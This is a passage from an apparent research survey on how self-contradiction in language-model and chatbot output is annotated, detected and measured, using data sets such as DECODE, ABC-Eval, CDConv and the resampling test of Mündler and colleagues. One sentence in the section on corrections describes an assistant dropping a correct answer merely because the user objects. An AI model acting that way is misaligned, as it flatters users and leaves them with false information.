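A low rate of self-contradiction is therefore a good sign only if a model's text is about as clear and specific as that of the models it is compared with. Today's leading models seldom produce the kind of gibberish that kept GPT-2 Small's rate low, but they still differ in how much they write and how many definite claims they make. A model that writes briefly or vaguely has fewer chances to contradict itself. Researchers could correct for this by counting the claims in each text and reporting contradictions per pair of related claims,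 though finding the related pairs would take a lot of extra work.

The settings used to generate text also affected the number of errors. When GPT-3 always chose the most probable next token, its text had more errors overall than GPT-2 XL's. Adding a penalty for tokens it had already used reduced its errors to about the journalists' level.

Small samples add further uncertainty. Dou and colleagues drew 50 GPT-3 paragraphs at random, counted the marks and repeated this 1,000 times. On average, a draw contained about 61 self-contradiction marks from about 500 readings, or around 5 percent of all marks. The standard deviation was about 12 marks, or 20 percent of the average. With 80 paragraphs per model and the same variability, it would fall to about 16 percent. The self-contradiction counts of two models would then have to differ by more than about 40 percent for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

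### Why each paragraph had ten readers

In the pilots, a single worker had only a low to moderate chance of noticing any given error, though most of what workers did mark was a real problem. Dou and colleagues responded by giving every paragraph to ten people. If each reader independently notices a contradiction with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of ten notices it is

$$1 - (1 - p)^{10}$$

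| Chance for one reader | Chance that at least one of ten notices |
|---|---|
| 0.09 | 0.61 |
| 0.20 | 0.89 |
| 0.30 | 0.97 |

The following table shows the results for five of the labels when each worker was scored against the other nine. The last column gives the share of marked words on which at least two of the ten workers agreed. The first row uses the published recall for self-contradiction.

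| Label | Precision | Recall | Two or more agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-Prompt | 0.88 | 0.31 | 61% |
| Redundant | 0.88 | 0.35 | 38% |
| Incoherent | 0.69 | 0.15 | 49% |
| Self-Contradiction | 0.51 | 0.09 | 26% |
| Commonsense | 0.17 | 0.02 | 20% |

The published figures for self-contradiction are consistent with one another. Of every 100 words that at least one worker marked as self-contradiction, 26 were marked by two or more workers and 74 by only one. If three workers marked each of the 26, there would be 78 marks that another worker shared and 74 that no one else did. Precision, the share of marks that another worker shared, would then be 78/152, or 0.51, which matches the published figure. The average worker would have 7.8 shared words, and the other nine would have marked 92.6 words between them. Recall, the share of those words that the worker also marked, would therefore be 0.08,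 close to the published 0.09.

"Precision" here is the share of a worker's marks that at least one other worker supported. The unsupported half may include real contradictions that only one worker noticed, and two workers can make the same mistake. Words that more than one worker marked were marked by about three in ten workers, which suggests that some marks were for fairly noticeable contradictions and a larger number were either very subtle or wrong.

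This is why 0.09 is not the probability that a reader notices a contradiction. It could be too low because the other nine workers' false alarms count as things the worker missed. It also falls when workers mark different amounts of text for the same error. In the shopping mall example, a worker who follows the instructions and marks only "restrict" gets a recall of 1/13, or 0.08, if one of the others marked the whole 13-word sentence. A worker who notices the problem but labels it Incoherent gets no credit.

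The estimated probability could also be too high, since it leaves out contradictions that all ten workers missed. To measure the true probability, researchers have to plant contradictions in a text, and readers miss many of those too.

Even with the correct average detection probability, the formula would be inaccurate because some contradictions are much easier to see than others. If half have a detection probability of 0.17 and half 0.01, the average is still 0.09, but ten readers would find only 47 percent of them, compared with 61 percent if all were equally visible. Adding readers mostly helps find contradictions that are moderately easy to see, while the hardest ones still go unnoticed.

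Dou and colleagues also trained a program on the workers' marks. For self-contradiction, its recall was 0.23, higher than a single worker's, but its precision was only 0.08. Of every 100 words it flagged, about 92 had not been marked as self-contradiction by any of the ten workers. The program is now only of historical interest, but its results illustrate how noisy these marks are as training data.

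### How many of the marks were real

Ten readers also produce more false alarms than one. If each reader independently has a 5 percent chance of marking a contradiction in a paragraph that has none, at least one of the ten will mark one in about 40 percent of such paragraphs. These false alarms matter little when a text is full of errors, but when it has few, they can outnumber the real errors.

Dou and colleagues compared news text by journalists with text from GPT-3 on its best settings, and workers marked about the same number of errors in both. One of the researchers then checked 160 of these marks, ten from each source for each of eight error labels, to decide which were justified. The researchers set aside marks on the journalists' text that pointed to links and advertisements left over from the web pages. After weighting the rest by how common each label was, they estimated that 48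 percent of the marked errors in GPT-3's text were real, compared with 9 percent in the journalists'.

If each source has 100 marks, 48 are real errors in one and 9 in the other, about a fivefold difference despite the equal totals. The workers raised more false alarms on the better text, 91 against 52, possibly because people paid to find errors keep looking until they find something, although the study did not test this. Off-Prompt was the most common error label on the journalists' paragraphs, which is odd because each journalist had also written the prompt. The researchers suspect that workers raise more false alarms with this label than with others.

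The 48 percent covers all eight labels together, so it is a poor estimate for self-contradiction alone, for which the researcher checked only ten marks per source. If five of those ten were real, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 19 to 81 percent. One person also made all the judgments, and for this label they depend heavily on how strictly self-contradiction is defined. Under the strict definition, even the packaging passage from the training material would be a false alarm.

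This problem would be worse if the study were repeated with current models. Their prose is much closer in polish to the journalists' paragraphs than GPT-3's was, so most unchecked marks would probably be false alarms. The raw count of marks would then depend more on the readers than on the models.

### What later schemes did with the label

The two large Chinese data sets that followed a similar approach had no label for self-contradiction. In *TGEA*, He, Peng and colleagues (2021) had workers check 47,058 sentences from a Chinese version of GPT-2 and sort the errors into 24 types. One sentence names six companies and then calls them the five most active stocks, which counts as a commonsense error about numbers. In another, a man with an unbearable stomach ache has been "working" for two days to treat his illness and lies in bed for days at a time, which counts as a commonsense error about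 motivation.

For every error in TGEA, whatever its type, workers also marked an "associated span", the other words that make it an error, which is very like an antecedent. The error and its associated span were on average only seven tokens apart, in texts of about 26 tokens, so contradictions across a long passage could hardly occur.

The workers also had to correct each error with the smallest possible change. This is awkward for contradictions because changing either statement may resolve them. He and colleagues told workers to prefer the first place where a correction was possible, whereas Scarecrow annotators mark the later statement and treat the earlier one as the antecedent. Two careful annotators using different schemes could therefore mark different statements in the same contradiction. Workers could discard a text that was ambiguous and hard to correct, and had to discard any with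 more than four errors. They discarded 4,291 texts and kept 12,176 with errors. Some of the discarded texts may well have contained contradictions with no obvious correction.

*TGEA 2.0* (Ge, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) expanded the collection to 195,629 sentences from four Chinese models and kept the same 24 error types. Annotators saw only the first usable sentence of each generated paragraph, because whole paragraphs were too hard to assess. If a sentence was unclear by itself, they could imagine a context for it. Because they saw only single sentences, they could not find contradictions between one sentence and the next, the kind in both of Scarecrow's main examples.

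Ge and colleagues' example of a number error shows a weakness in marking contradictions as pairs. A university lists 18 students who have had to leave, blacklists 15 of them, and the remaining 11 resign. Any two of these figures are compatible, but all three cannot be right, because 18 minus 15 is 3. Instead of an associated span, Ge and colleagues had annotators mark the smallest set of words from which someone could detect and correct the error without reading the rest of the sentence. Here that set contains all three numbers, whereas a scheme that pairs a later statement with one antecedent has no natural place for the third.

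Self-contradiction returned as a category in *HAD* in 2025. The bigger recent change is that researchers now also ask language models to mark errors, and compare their marks with people's. Low agreement is still a problem. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), two people marked errors in the same summaries. On the longer summaries, one marked 176 errors and the other 154. Their F1 was about 0.34 when any overlap between marks counted as a match and 0.20 when the labels also had to be the same. On the shorter summaries, the scores were 0.28 and 0.11. Gemma 3, an open model from Google, agreed with the first annotator even less than the second annotator did.

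Translation researchers have found better agreement, but it is still modest. In *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026), the best F1 between human annotators on overlapping marks was 0.51. Agreement was much worse for rare errors. For passages left untranslated, the score between human annotators was 0.12, and all four language models scored zero against them. These figures don't measure self-contradiction, but it is also rare, making up only about one in twenty marks in GPT-3's paragraphs. A language model could therefore mark common errors as well as a person does and still judge self-contradiction poorly, with little effect on its overall score.

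## Turn-by-turn labels of contradictions in chatbot conversations

In a conversation that Nie and colleagues published, a person asks a chatbot what it does for a living, and the bot says it is a stay-at-home mom. When the person asks how many kids it has, the bot replies, "I don't have any kids yet, but I plan on getting married soon." Unlike the furlough passage, this is a contradiction even under the strict definition, since a mother has at least one child. The contradiction appeared only because the person asked a follow-up question, so counts of contradictions in conversation depend on the user as well as the bot.

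### DECODE

The exchange comes from DECODE, a data set for training and testing programs that detect contradictions in dialogue. Most of it doesn't involve chatbots. Crowd workers read the start of a conversation between two people and added one or two messages, so that the last message contradicted something earlier. They also marked the earlier messages involved in the contradiction. A limit of 20 examples per worker kept any one person's habits from dominating. The workers wrote 17,713 contradictions, and the 4,121 that three other people confirmed went into the development and test sets.

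Other workers chatted with various bots and marked each message in which the bot contradicted itself. The resulting test set has 764 conversations, half of which end in a contradiction by the bot. Three more people checked every label.

The even split makes programs easier to compare, but it doesn't show how often bots naturally contradict themselves. Nie and colleagues also told some workers to try to make the bots contradict themselves. Of all 8,933 messages in these conversations, 381 are contradictions, or about 4 percent. This isn't a natural rate either, because it comes from the same selected conversations, including those in which workers tried to provoke contradictions.

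To detect contradictions, Nie and colleagues trained a classifier that takes two messages and returns a score $f$ between 0 and 1 for how likely they are to conflict. The program compares the latest message $u_n$ with every earlier message by the same speaker, a set called $S$, and keeps the highest score:

$$\hat{y} = \max_{u_i \in S} f(u_i, u_n)$$

If the result is above 0.5, the program reports a contradiction. This works for the stay-at-home mom because her two messages conflict even without the user's questions. It fails when the meaning of a message depends on what the other speaker said, because the program's input excludes the other speaker's messages.

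Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *CDCONV*, give examples of two errors that can occur when a bot's answers are compared without the user's questions. The first is a missed contradiction. A user asks which animals a bot likes, and it answers "Dogs, cats". The user then asks which animals it dislikes, and it names cats. Without the first question, "Dogs, cats" doesn't show that the bot likes cats, so there is nothing for the second answer to contradict. The second error is a false contradiction. A bot says it loves rice, then answers "I dislike!" to a question about noodles. The two answers look contradictory without the question about noodles, but they are consistent.

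The rule also can't detect a message that contradicts itself, because it only compares the latest message with earlier ones. False alarms become more likely as a conversation grows. If each harmless pair has a 1 percent chance of scoring above 0.5, and the pairs are independent, a message that follows 14 others has about a 13 percent chance of at least one false alarm.

Nie and colleagues also tried giving the classifier the whole conversation at once. When trained only on DECODE, this version was more accurate than the pairwise rule on contradictions written by people (97 percent against 93) but less accurate on those produced by bots (70 percent against 85). In another test, the researchers deleted the earlier messages that the last one contradicted, so that no contradiction remained. The whole-conversation version still reported a contradiction in about two-thirds of cases, compared with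 about a fifth for the pairwise rule. It had apparently learned to recognize how people write deliberate contradictions, which helps little with bots because they contradict themselves by accident.

Even the pairwise rule raised many false alarms when contradictions were rare, as they are outside the balanced test set. When Nie and colleagues ran it on all the bots' messages, it found 74 percent of the contradictions, but only 24 percent of its alarms were correct.

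### ABC-Eval

In *Don't Forget Your ABC's*, Finch, Finch and Choi (2022) used chats that were closer to ordinary conversation. They had 46 undergraduates chat with four bots about anything they liked, and collected 100 conversations per bot, averaging about 30 messages each, half of them from the bot. Outside annotators then labelled every bot message for 16 behaviours, a method called ABC-Eval. In an early pilot, annotators had to keep four to nine labels in mind at once and barely agreed, with an alpha of 0.18. In the main study, annotators trained on three practice conversations and then worked with at most four related labels at a time.

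Two of the labels depend on whose statement the bot contradicts. "Self contradiction" means the bot contradicts something it said earlier. In a pilot conversation, for example, a bot said it hadn't been to church in a long time, then said in its next message that it had probably never been to a church service in its life. "Partner contradiction" means the bot contradicts or misremembers something the user said. The user's statement then serves as a source, and users are usually right about their own lives.

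The partner contradiction label is broader than its name suggests. Finch, Paek and Choi (2023) wrote definitions of both labels for ChatGPT in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Automated Dialogue Analysis*. Their definition of partner contradiction includes asking a question the user has already answered and assuming things about the user that the bot couldn't know. Neither has to conflict with anything the user said, so a higher count for partner contradiction than for self-contradiction doesn't show that bots contradict users more often than themselves.

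Across the four bots, self-contradictions and partner contradictions each appeared in about 5 percent of bot messages. In the 108 conversations that two people labelled, the rates were about 6 percent for self-contradiction, or roughly one per conversation, and 9 percent for partner contradiction. Zheng and colleagues also found about one contradiction per conversation in 200 chats with two Chinese bots, EVA and PLATO, but they counted several kinds of contradiction together. All these bots are now obsolete.

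The average does not show the clear differences between the bots. Finch and colleagues compared the bots on each label, using 32 conversations per bot. Rates of self-contradiction differed at the 1 percent significance level for five of the six pairs of bots. With about 480 messages per bot, the highest and lowest rates must have been several percentage points apart to produce such clear differences. Rates of partner contradiction differed for no pairs at that level and for one pair at the 5 percent level. The researchers caution that the four bots may have had similar rates by coincidence.

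Agreement between annotators was moderate. In the conversations with two sets of labels, annotators marked about 101 of the 1,634 bot messages as self-contradictions in each set, and about 45 messages in both. Raw agreement was 93 percent, but the F1 between the two sets was only 0.44, which corresponds to a kappa of about 0.41. For partner contradiction, the F1 was 0.49 and the kappa about 0.44.

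The DECODE detector reached an F1 of 0.31 for self-contradiction against the same human labels, and the 2023 version of ChatGPT reached 0.21. ChatGPT's mistakes across the various labels included attributing statements to the wrong speaker. In one case it attributed a user's remark to the bot and so reported that the bot had contradicted itself.

Conversations with self-contradictions also tended to get lower ratings from users. After each conversation, the students rated its quality from 1 to 5, and Finch and colleagues tested how well each label predicted the ratings. Self-contradiction was substantially related to quality and added information the other labels lacked. The amount of knowledge a bot displayed was a poor predictor. The students gave the ratings and other people gave the labels, so a student's bad mood can't explain the link. The link is still only a correlation, and a bot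 that often contradicts itself may be worse in other ways too.

Rating a whole conversation for consistency takes much less work than labelling every message, but it is less precise. The ratings differed significantly at the 1 percent level between only one pair of bots. They also depend on who does the rating. In *Exploring the Impact of Human Evaluator Group on Chat-Oriented Dialogue Evaluation*, Finch, Finch and Choi (2023) found agreement (alpha) of 0.36 among professional annotators, but only 0.20 between those annotators and the students who had taken part in the conversations.

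### Choosing less contradictory replies

A detector can also help a bot avoid contradictions. The bot drafts several replies, the detector scores them, and the software sends the one with the lowest contradiction score. One of the four bots in ABC-Eval worked this way, combining Facebook's BlenderBot chatbot with the DECODE detector. ABC-Eval did not include the same bot without the detector, so its results can't show whether the detector helped. The nearest comparison is BlenderBot 2, a later version with other changes.

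Nie and colleagues directly compared BlenderBot's replies with and without the detector. They took points in its past conversations, half of them points where it had contradicted itself, and had it write new replies both ways. The table gives the share of new replies that contradicted an earlier one, first as counted by the detector and then as judged by people.

| How the software chose a reply | Detector | People |
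|---|---|---|
| Search for the most probable reply | 38.1% | 38.3% |
| The same, with detector | 22.7% | 32.0% |
| Random sampling | 29.0% | 31.8% |
| The same, with detector | 1.1% | 25.6% |

By human judgment, the detector reduced contradictions by about six percentage points with either method, a modest gain. The starting rates are high because of how the researchers chose the test points. Under random sampling, the detector flagged almost no contradictions in the selected replies, but people still found them in a quarter of those replies. Picking the reply with the lowest score favours contradictions that the detector misses, so researchers can't use the same detector to measure the improvement. Nie and colleagues warn that the detector's scores are too optimistic.

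By the detector's count, the first method improved much less than random sampling, apparently because its candidate replies were often rewordings of one another. When the detector flagged the best candidate, it flagged many of the others too. Drawing 20 random replies and sending the most probable one, without the detector, gave a contradiction rate of 29.0 percent by human judgment, lower than the rate for the first method with the detector.

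### Written, requested and unprompted contradictions

Natural contradictions are rare, so researchers have looked for quicker ways to collect contradictions. In *Red Teaming Language Models for Processing Contradictory Dialogues*, Wen, Li and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT write 6,130 short conversations in which one speaker contradicts itself, each with an explanation of the conflict. In *A Large Collection of Model-generated Contradictory Responses for Consistency-aware Dialogue Systems*, Sato, Akama and colleagues (2024) collected contradictions that eight models made without being asked to. They gave the models existing conversations that ended in a follow-up question, and three workers checked each reply against the earlier message that the question was about. DECODE offered some support for using follow-up questions, which had prompted 25 of the 50 bot contradictions that Sato and colleagues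 sampled from it.

| Data set | Origin of the contradictions | Number | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | people asked to write them | 17,713 | all three checkers confirmed 4,121 |
| Wen and colleagues | ChatGPT, asked to write them | 6,130 | kappa 0.76 on 200 conversations |
| Sato and colleagues | eight models, not asked to contradict themselves | 10,503 | kappa 0.41 to 0.47 |

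The kappa of 0.76 comes from two annotators who judged the quality of contradictions in conversations that ChatGPT had written to contain them, whereas Sato and colleagues' workers had to decide whether there was a contradiction at all. It therefore doesn't show that people are better at noticing contradictions written by ChatGPT. Contradictions written on request also tend to be blunt. In one of Wen and colleagues' examples, a speaker says it didn't go to last night's concert, then calls that concert the best it has ever been to.

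Contradictions that models make unprompted are often less clear than those people write. In one of Sato and colleagues' examples, a speaker has had a promising job interview. Asked how it went, the model, answering as the speaker, says it went well "because they called me back to set up an interview." That is a contradiction if there is only one interview, but not if the employer wants a second. Sato and colleagues found that when at least one worker saw a contradiction, the other two agreed 78.4 percent of the time for contradictions written by people, but only 30.4 percent of the time for the models' replies.

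The measured contradiction rate depends on how many annotators have to agree. In a preliminary test, Sato and colleagues showed each of 700 replies from seven models to ten workers. They randomly sampled the conversations from those ending in a question and did not use a detector to pick the replies. At least one worker saw a contradiction in 27.7 percent of the replies, at least two in 9.6 percent, at least three in 4.7 percent and at least four in 1.6 percent.

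Models also contradict themselves within a single message, which people rarely do even when asked to write a contradiction. One model wrote that it had been to a place and then that it had never visited the country the place was in. Sato and colleagues sampled 50 contradictory replies from each of eight models and found such conflicts in 8 to 24 percent of the replies from seven of them. They found none in the replies from the eighth, ChatGPT, or in 200 human-written contradictions from DECODE. The pairwise rule can't compare two parts of the same message, but it may still detect a conflict between one part and an earlier message.

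Zheng and colleagues found the same kind of error in Chinese. In the 200 natural conversations they read, 16 percent of the contradictions were within a single reply, as when a bot says it has no children, "only" a daughter. In another 18 percent, the bot confused its role with the user's. A further 54 percent conflicted with earlier parts of the conversation, and the rest mostly contradicted facts about the world or the time of the chat.

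They then built CDConv, a set of about 12,000 conversations of two exchanges each, by trying to provoke contradictions from the same two bots. Some second questions reworded the first or reversed its meaning, and others asked about something already mentioned. Averaged over these methods, 39 percent of EVA's second replies and 30 percent of PLATO's contained a contradiction. The most effective method was to ask the bot whether it knew something the user had just said. For example, a user remarks that chrysanthemums bloom in autumn, and the bot replies that autumn is its lucky season. When the user then asks which season chrysanthemums bloom in, the bot says it doesn't know. CDConv classes this as a conflict with the conversation's history, a category that includes both what ABC-Eval would call self-contradictions and what it would call partner contradictions.

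### What the differences do to detectors

A detector trained on one kind of contradiction can do badly on another. Sato and colleagues trained one detector on human-written contradictions from DECODE and another on the same number of model-generated ones. The table shows each detector's accuracy on three balanced tests, where guessing would score about 50 percent.

| Test set | Trained on human-written examples | Trained on model-made examples |
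|---|---|---|
| Human-written contradictions | 95.2% | 84.2% |
| Sato and colleagues' model replies | 54.0% to 65.5% | 69.0% to 80.0% |
| DECODE's conversations with bots | 74.9% | 78.7% |

The detector trained on human-written examples (middle row) scored close to guessing, while the detector trained on model-made examples scored between 69 and 80 percent, depending on the model. Part of that gap comes from how Sato and colleagues chose the replies. To gather contradictions efficiently, they drew up to 100 candidate replies from each model and kept the one that a DECODE detector scored as most contradictory. The non-contradictory replies in the test set are therefore ones that such a detector was likely to get wrong.

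DECODE's own conversations with bots don't have this problem, and the gap there is only about four points. When Sato and colleagues trained a detector on all of DECODE, about twice as many examples, its accuracy on those conversations rose to 82.9 percent, higher than that of the detector trained on model-made examples. They suggest this is because both parts of DECODE include conversations between people meeting for the first time. Training on real model errors seems to help, but less than the middle row implies.

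In Wen and colleagues' data, ChatGPT wrote all the contradictory conversations, while the harmless ones came from two older collections of human dialogue. After training, Mistral-7B, a small open model, could tell the two kinds apart with 97.4 percent accuracy, up from 63.8 percent. But a program could score well by recognising ChatGPT's style without comparing any statements.

### Changes of mind and corrections

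Suppose an assistant says that the Eiffel Tower opened in 1899 and later writes, "Sorry, that was wrong. It opened in 1889." The two dates conflict, but the assistant has withdrawn the first, so it no longer asserts both. None of the data sets in this section has a separate label for such corrections, and an annotator who took the wording of "self contradiction" literally could mark one as a fault.

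A detector that uses the pairwise rule has the same problem, because it would compare the correction with the original mistake and probably give the correction a high contradiction score. Software that used the rule to choose replies could then prefer one that repeated the wrong date.

Changes of mind are harder to classify because tastes and plans can change during a conversation, though past events can't. In a CDConv example, a bot says it has eaten breakfast and, when the user asks again, says it hasn't yet. The reverse order would have been consistent, since the bot could have eaten in between.

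Time also matters in one ABC-Eval conversation, where a bot says it hasn't heard of the singer Doja Cat. The user recommends an album, and in its next message the bot praises the whole album's distinctive sound. A person might come to love the album later, but would have had no time to listen to it between the two messages. The human annotator marked a self-contradiction here, but ChatGPT did not.

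Some examples that researchers label as contradictions could be read as one speaker persuading another. In an example from DECODE, one person hopes that another will stay in touch with some old friends. The other replies that friends sometimes grow apart. The first says, "Yeah, that's true," and advises forgetting about them. The first speaker's advice has changed, but the speaker has acknowledged a reason for changing it.

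In many of Wen and colleagues' examples, a speaker dislikes something, the user praises it, and the speaker then agrees. One speaker calls heavy metal noisy and aggressive, then agrees with the user that it has unparalleled energy and passion. Someone could sincerely hold both views, or be persuaded of the second. The concert example can't be explained this way, because praise can't change whether someone attended a concert the night before.

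An open change of position isn't always an improvement. An assistant may give the right answer, then apologise and abandon it just because the user objects. To separate cases like this from justified corrections, annotators would need to record whether the speaker withdrew the earlier statement and whether anything in between justified the withdrawal.

### Current assistants

No published study appears to have used human labels to count how often the assistants of 2025 and 2026 contradict themselves in long conversations. The closest evidence is an older data set by Sato and colleagues. Although they selected for contradictions, only 3 percent of the ChatGPT replies they kept were contradictory, compared with 58 percent for BlenderBot 2. That is a large improvement, but the questions referred back at most five messages.

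Newer studies each lack something needed for such a count. For *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025), trained annotators labelled 400 real conversations, but each had only two exchanges, so only one pair of assistant replies could conflict. A typical ABC-Eval conversation has 15 replies, which make 105 pairs that could conflict.

*Data Selection for Multi-turn Dialogue Instruction Tuning* (2026) covers contradiction among other errors in conversations, but a GPT model assigns the labels. *RankJudge* (2026), a test for models that judge conversations, creates contradictions deliberately by instructing a model to contradict an earlier reply subtly, for example by changing "primary factor" to "one of several factors". A primary factor can be one of several, so this example isn't a contradiction under the strict definition.

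## Contradictions found by asking the model for the same fact twice

Readers can find a contradiction only if both statements are on the page, and most texts give each fact once. Mündler and colleagues therefore looked for resampled contradictions, in which a model gives conflicting versions of a fact when asked for it twice. In a study presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2024, they found self-contradictions in 17.7 percent of ChatGPT's sentences, which is the best-known figure on the subject.

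### How the test works

In the paper's main example, ChatGPT describes William T. Freeman, a professor at MIT. It first calls him a renowned researcher in artificial intelligence and computer vision. The next sentence is "He was born on August 15, 1955, in the United States." The test of that sentence has four steps.

1. A small language model extracts a triple from the sentence, consisting of a subject ("He"), a relation ("was born") and an object (the details of the birth).
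2. The program hides the object. It gives ChatGPT the text that came before the sentence and asks for a next sentence that fills the gap in "He; was born; _". ChatGPT does not see its original sentence.
3. ChatGPT writes "He was born in 1960."
4. A judge compares the two versions. In the automatic version of the test the judge is a language model, which first explains whether the statements conflict and then answers yes or no.

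Freeman was born in 1957, so both versions are wrong. Sentences contain 1.6 triples on average, so the program can test one sentence several times. A sentence counts as contradictory if any of the second versions conflicts with it.

Hiding the object keeps the second version on the same subject but lets the model give a different answer. This test produced contradictions for 17.7 percent of sentences. The researchers also tried other ways of getting a second version. Asking ChatGPT to rephrase its sentence produced contradictions for only 0.2 percent, because a paraphrase keeps the meaning. Asking it to continue the text produced 5.1 percent, because the new sentence was often about something else. Having it write and answer questions about the sentence produced 10.3 percent. The measured rate therefore depends on the test as well as on the model.

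Random sampling explains only a small part of the figure. At the usual settings, ChatGPT drew its first version at random from the likely continuations, and the automatic judge flagged 18.3 percent of sentences. When the researchers set the randomness to zero for both versions, the judge still flagged 17.4 percent, so the change of instructions was enough to change the answer.

### What the 17.7 percent counts

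ChatGPT's description of Freeman gives one birth date, 1955, and nothing else in it conflicts with that date. The 17.7 percent is the share of sentences for which a second version, written for comparison, conflicted with the first. Those sentences did not necessarily conflict with anything else in the text. The abstract makes this easy to misread because Mündler and colleagues define self-contradiction there as two contradictory sentences "within the same context".

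The sentence the user saw may be correct even when the model's second version contradicts it. Vicuna, a small open model, wrote that the television series *Black Mirror* debuted on Channel 4 in 2011 and later moved to Netflix, which is true. When asked for the same fact again, it wrote that the series debuted on Netflix in 2011. A user would have seen only the first version.

The test can also miss a contradiction within a single text. In GPT-4's description of François Richard, a French clergyman, the researchers report a conflict over when he became a cardinal, which is given as 1890 in the text and 1896 in the second version. But GPT-4 also wrote in the first sentence of the text that he served as Archbishop of Paris from 1886, and a few sentences later that he became archbishop on January 6, 1887. No step of the test compares those two sentences. Mündler and colleagues acknowledge that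 their method handles only sentences written for the same position in a text. Their study therefore gives no rate of within-text contradiction for any model.

### The annotation and the rates for four models

The main test set contains 360 descriptions, with four models each describing 30 subjects three times. The subjects ranged from Homer Simpson to the 1990–91 season of the Austrian Hockey League, and the researchers chose most of them at random from lists of Wikipedia articles. They left out subjects for which the models refused to give useful information or wrote something irrelevant.

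Three of the paper's authors, all computer science students, labelled the pairs of statements. One labelled all of them and the other two labelled separate parts, so each pair had two independent labels. They then discussed their disagreements and kept the first annotator's label where they still disagreed. Cohen's kappa for self-contradiction was 0.889 and 0.827, presumably one figure for each pair of annotators. It is unclear whether these were calculated before or after the discussion, which the researchers say greatly improved the labels. If they were calculated afterwards, they overstate how well people agree independently. The task was also easier than labelling whole conversations, because annotators had both statements in front of them.

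| Model | Sentences per description | Sentences with a conflicting second version | Such sentences per description | Contradictions that online text could not settle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 12.5 | 15.7% | 2.0 | 27.5% |
| ChatGPT | 9.6 | 17.7% | 1.7 | 35.2% |
| Llama 2 70B | 11.3 | 19.0% | 2.1 | 30.1% |
| Vicuna 13B | 7.3 | 22.9% | 1.7 | 20.5% |

The fourth column is the product of the two before it. GPT-4 had the lowest rate per sentence, but its descriptions contained more of these sentences than ChatGPT's or Vicuna's because it wrote the most. With roughly 1,100 sentences tested for GPT-4 and 860 for ChatGPT, the two-point gap between them could be due to chance. The comparison with the two open models, Llama 2 and Vicuna, is also slightly uneven. They wrote their second versions with randomness turned on to avoid repetitive text, which may have added some conflicts, while GPT-4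 and ChatGPT had it turned off. All four models are now obsolete.

The share of sentences flagged also depends on the subjects chosen. When the researchers ran ChatGPT on another 100 subjects, the automatic judge flagged only 12.7 percent of sentences, and it flagged fewer for well-known subjects than for obscure ones.

"False" is too strong a word for the 63.1 percent of ChatGPT's contradictions in which both sentences were reportedly false. The annotators searched online for each claim and labelled it non-factual if they found no supporting text. Online text could not settle 35.2 percent of the contradictions, and both sentences in those pairs would normally count as non-factual under this rule. If all of those pairs are among the 63.1 percent, the annotators found evidence against both sentences in only about 28 percent of ChatGPT's contradictions.

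### An estimate for question answering

The researchers also tested answers to 1,500 questions from PopQA, a collection of factual questions. Labelling every pair by hand would have taken too long, so they used ChatGPT to judge the pairs and checked only those it flagged. On the descriptions, ChatGPT had detected its own contradictions with a precision of 0.84 and a recall of 0.83. Vicuna's recall was only 0.25, and one of its explanations was that being born in Nebraska did not conflict with being born in California because both are states.

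In one version of the experiment, software retrieved relevant text and gave it to ChatGPT along with the question. The judge flagged 12.7 percent of these answers, and 83.8 percent of the flags were correct:

$$0.127 \times 0.838 \approx 0.106$$

About 10.6 percent of the answers therefore had a confirmed contradiction, compared with 15.1 percent without retrieval. For Llama 2, retrieval lowered the figure from 30.2 to 16.0 percent. These are minimum estimates because they leave out contradictions that the judge missed. If it missed the same share here as in the descriptions, the 10.6 percent would rise to about 12.8 percent. With retrieval, many of the remaining contradictions arose when the retrieved text was irrelevant or lacked the answer.

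### Does a contradiction guarantee a falsehood?

Mündler and colleagues argue that a contradiction always reveals a falsehood. They are right under the strict definition, because at least one of the two sentences must be false. A program can establish this without looking anything up, which is the method's main attraction.

Under the loose definition, a contradiction means only that at least one of the two statements is probably false. Llama 2 wrote that Prince Albert of Saxe-Altenburg "was known for his conservative views and his support for the Austrian monarchy". In a second version, it wrote that he was known for his liberal policies and his support for the arts. The researchers present this pair as a contradiction that online text could not settle, but a nineteenth-century prince could have been a firm monarchist and still have pursued some liberal policies. The pair is a reason to doubt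 the description, but it doesn't prove that any of it is false.

Small differences in wording can also decide whether two statements contradict each other. In one of Vicuna's pairs, a song "reached number 9" on the Billboard Hot 100 in one version and "reached number 21" in the other. Both could be true, because a song can pass 21 on its way up to 9, but they would contradict each other if the wording in both had been "peaked at". The PlayStation pair, eighth generation against fourth, is a contradiction only because ChatGPT wrote of the eighth generation "of consoles in the PlayStation series". The PlayStation 4 does belong to the eighth generation of home consoles across all manufacturers, so both sentences would have been true if the first had called it "an eighth-generation console".

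Even a strict contradiction does not show whether the original sentence, the one the user received, was false. Annotators rejected both sentences in 63.1 percent of ChatGPT's contradictions. In the other 36.9 percent, the supported sentence could be either the original or the second version. The original could therefore have lacked support in anywhere from 63.1 to 100 percent of the contradictions.

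### Errors that come out the same every time

The reverse inference, from agreement to truth, fails even under the strict definition. Suppose a model gives answer $k$ to a question with probability $p_k$, and any two different answers conflict. The chance that two independent answers conflict is

$$1 - \sum_k p_k^2$$

If the model spreads its answers evenly over 1955, 1957 and 1960, two-thirds of pairs will conflict. If it always answers 1957, the correct year, or always answers 1955, no pairs will conflict. The formula depends only on how spread out the answers are, not on which is true.

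Some model errors change when the question is repeated, while others stay the same. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reports asking an open model three times for a researcher's birthday and getting 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong. Asking twice would have exposed the error. Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, describe a multiple-choice question about a pregnant patient and a test for Lyme disease. One version of Llama 3 changed its choice of drug when they reordered the options. Another version consistently chose tetracycline, a more dangerous answer because the drug has known risks in pregnancy. A single text can contain both kinds of error. *DECK* (2026) gives the hypothetical case of a biography that repeats a common misconception every time the model writes it but changes its obscure dates.

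Mündler and colleagues concede that models can be consistently wrong, and *A statistical measure of trust in generative AI* (2026) raises the same objection to their method. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how often models repeat their errors. Whenever a model answered a question wrongly, they randomly sampled 15 more answers and called the error self-consistent if all 16 had the same meaning. They tested nine models from the Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families of 2024. On science questions, larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples than smaller models did, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. Resampling could therefore expose a smaller share of the larger models' errors.

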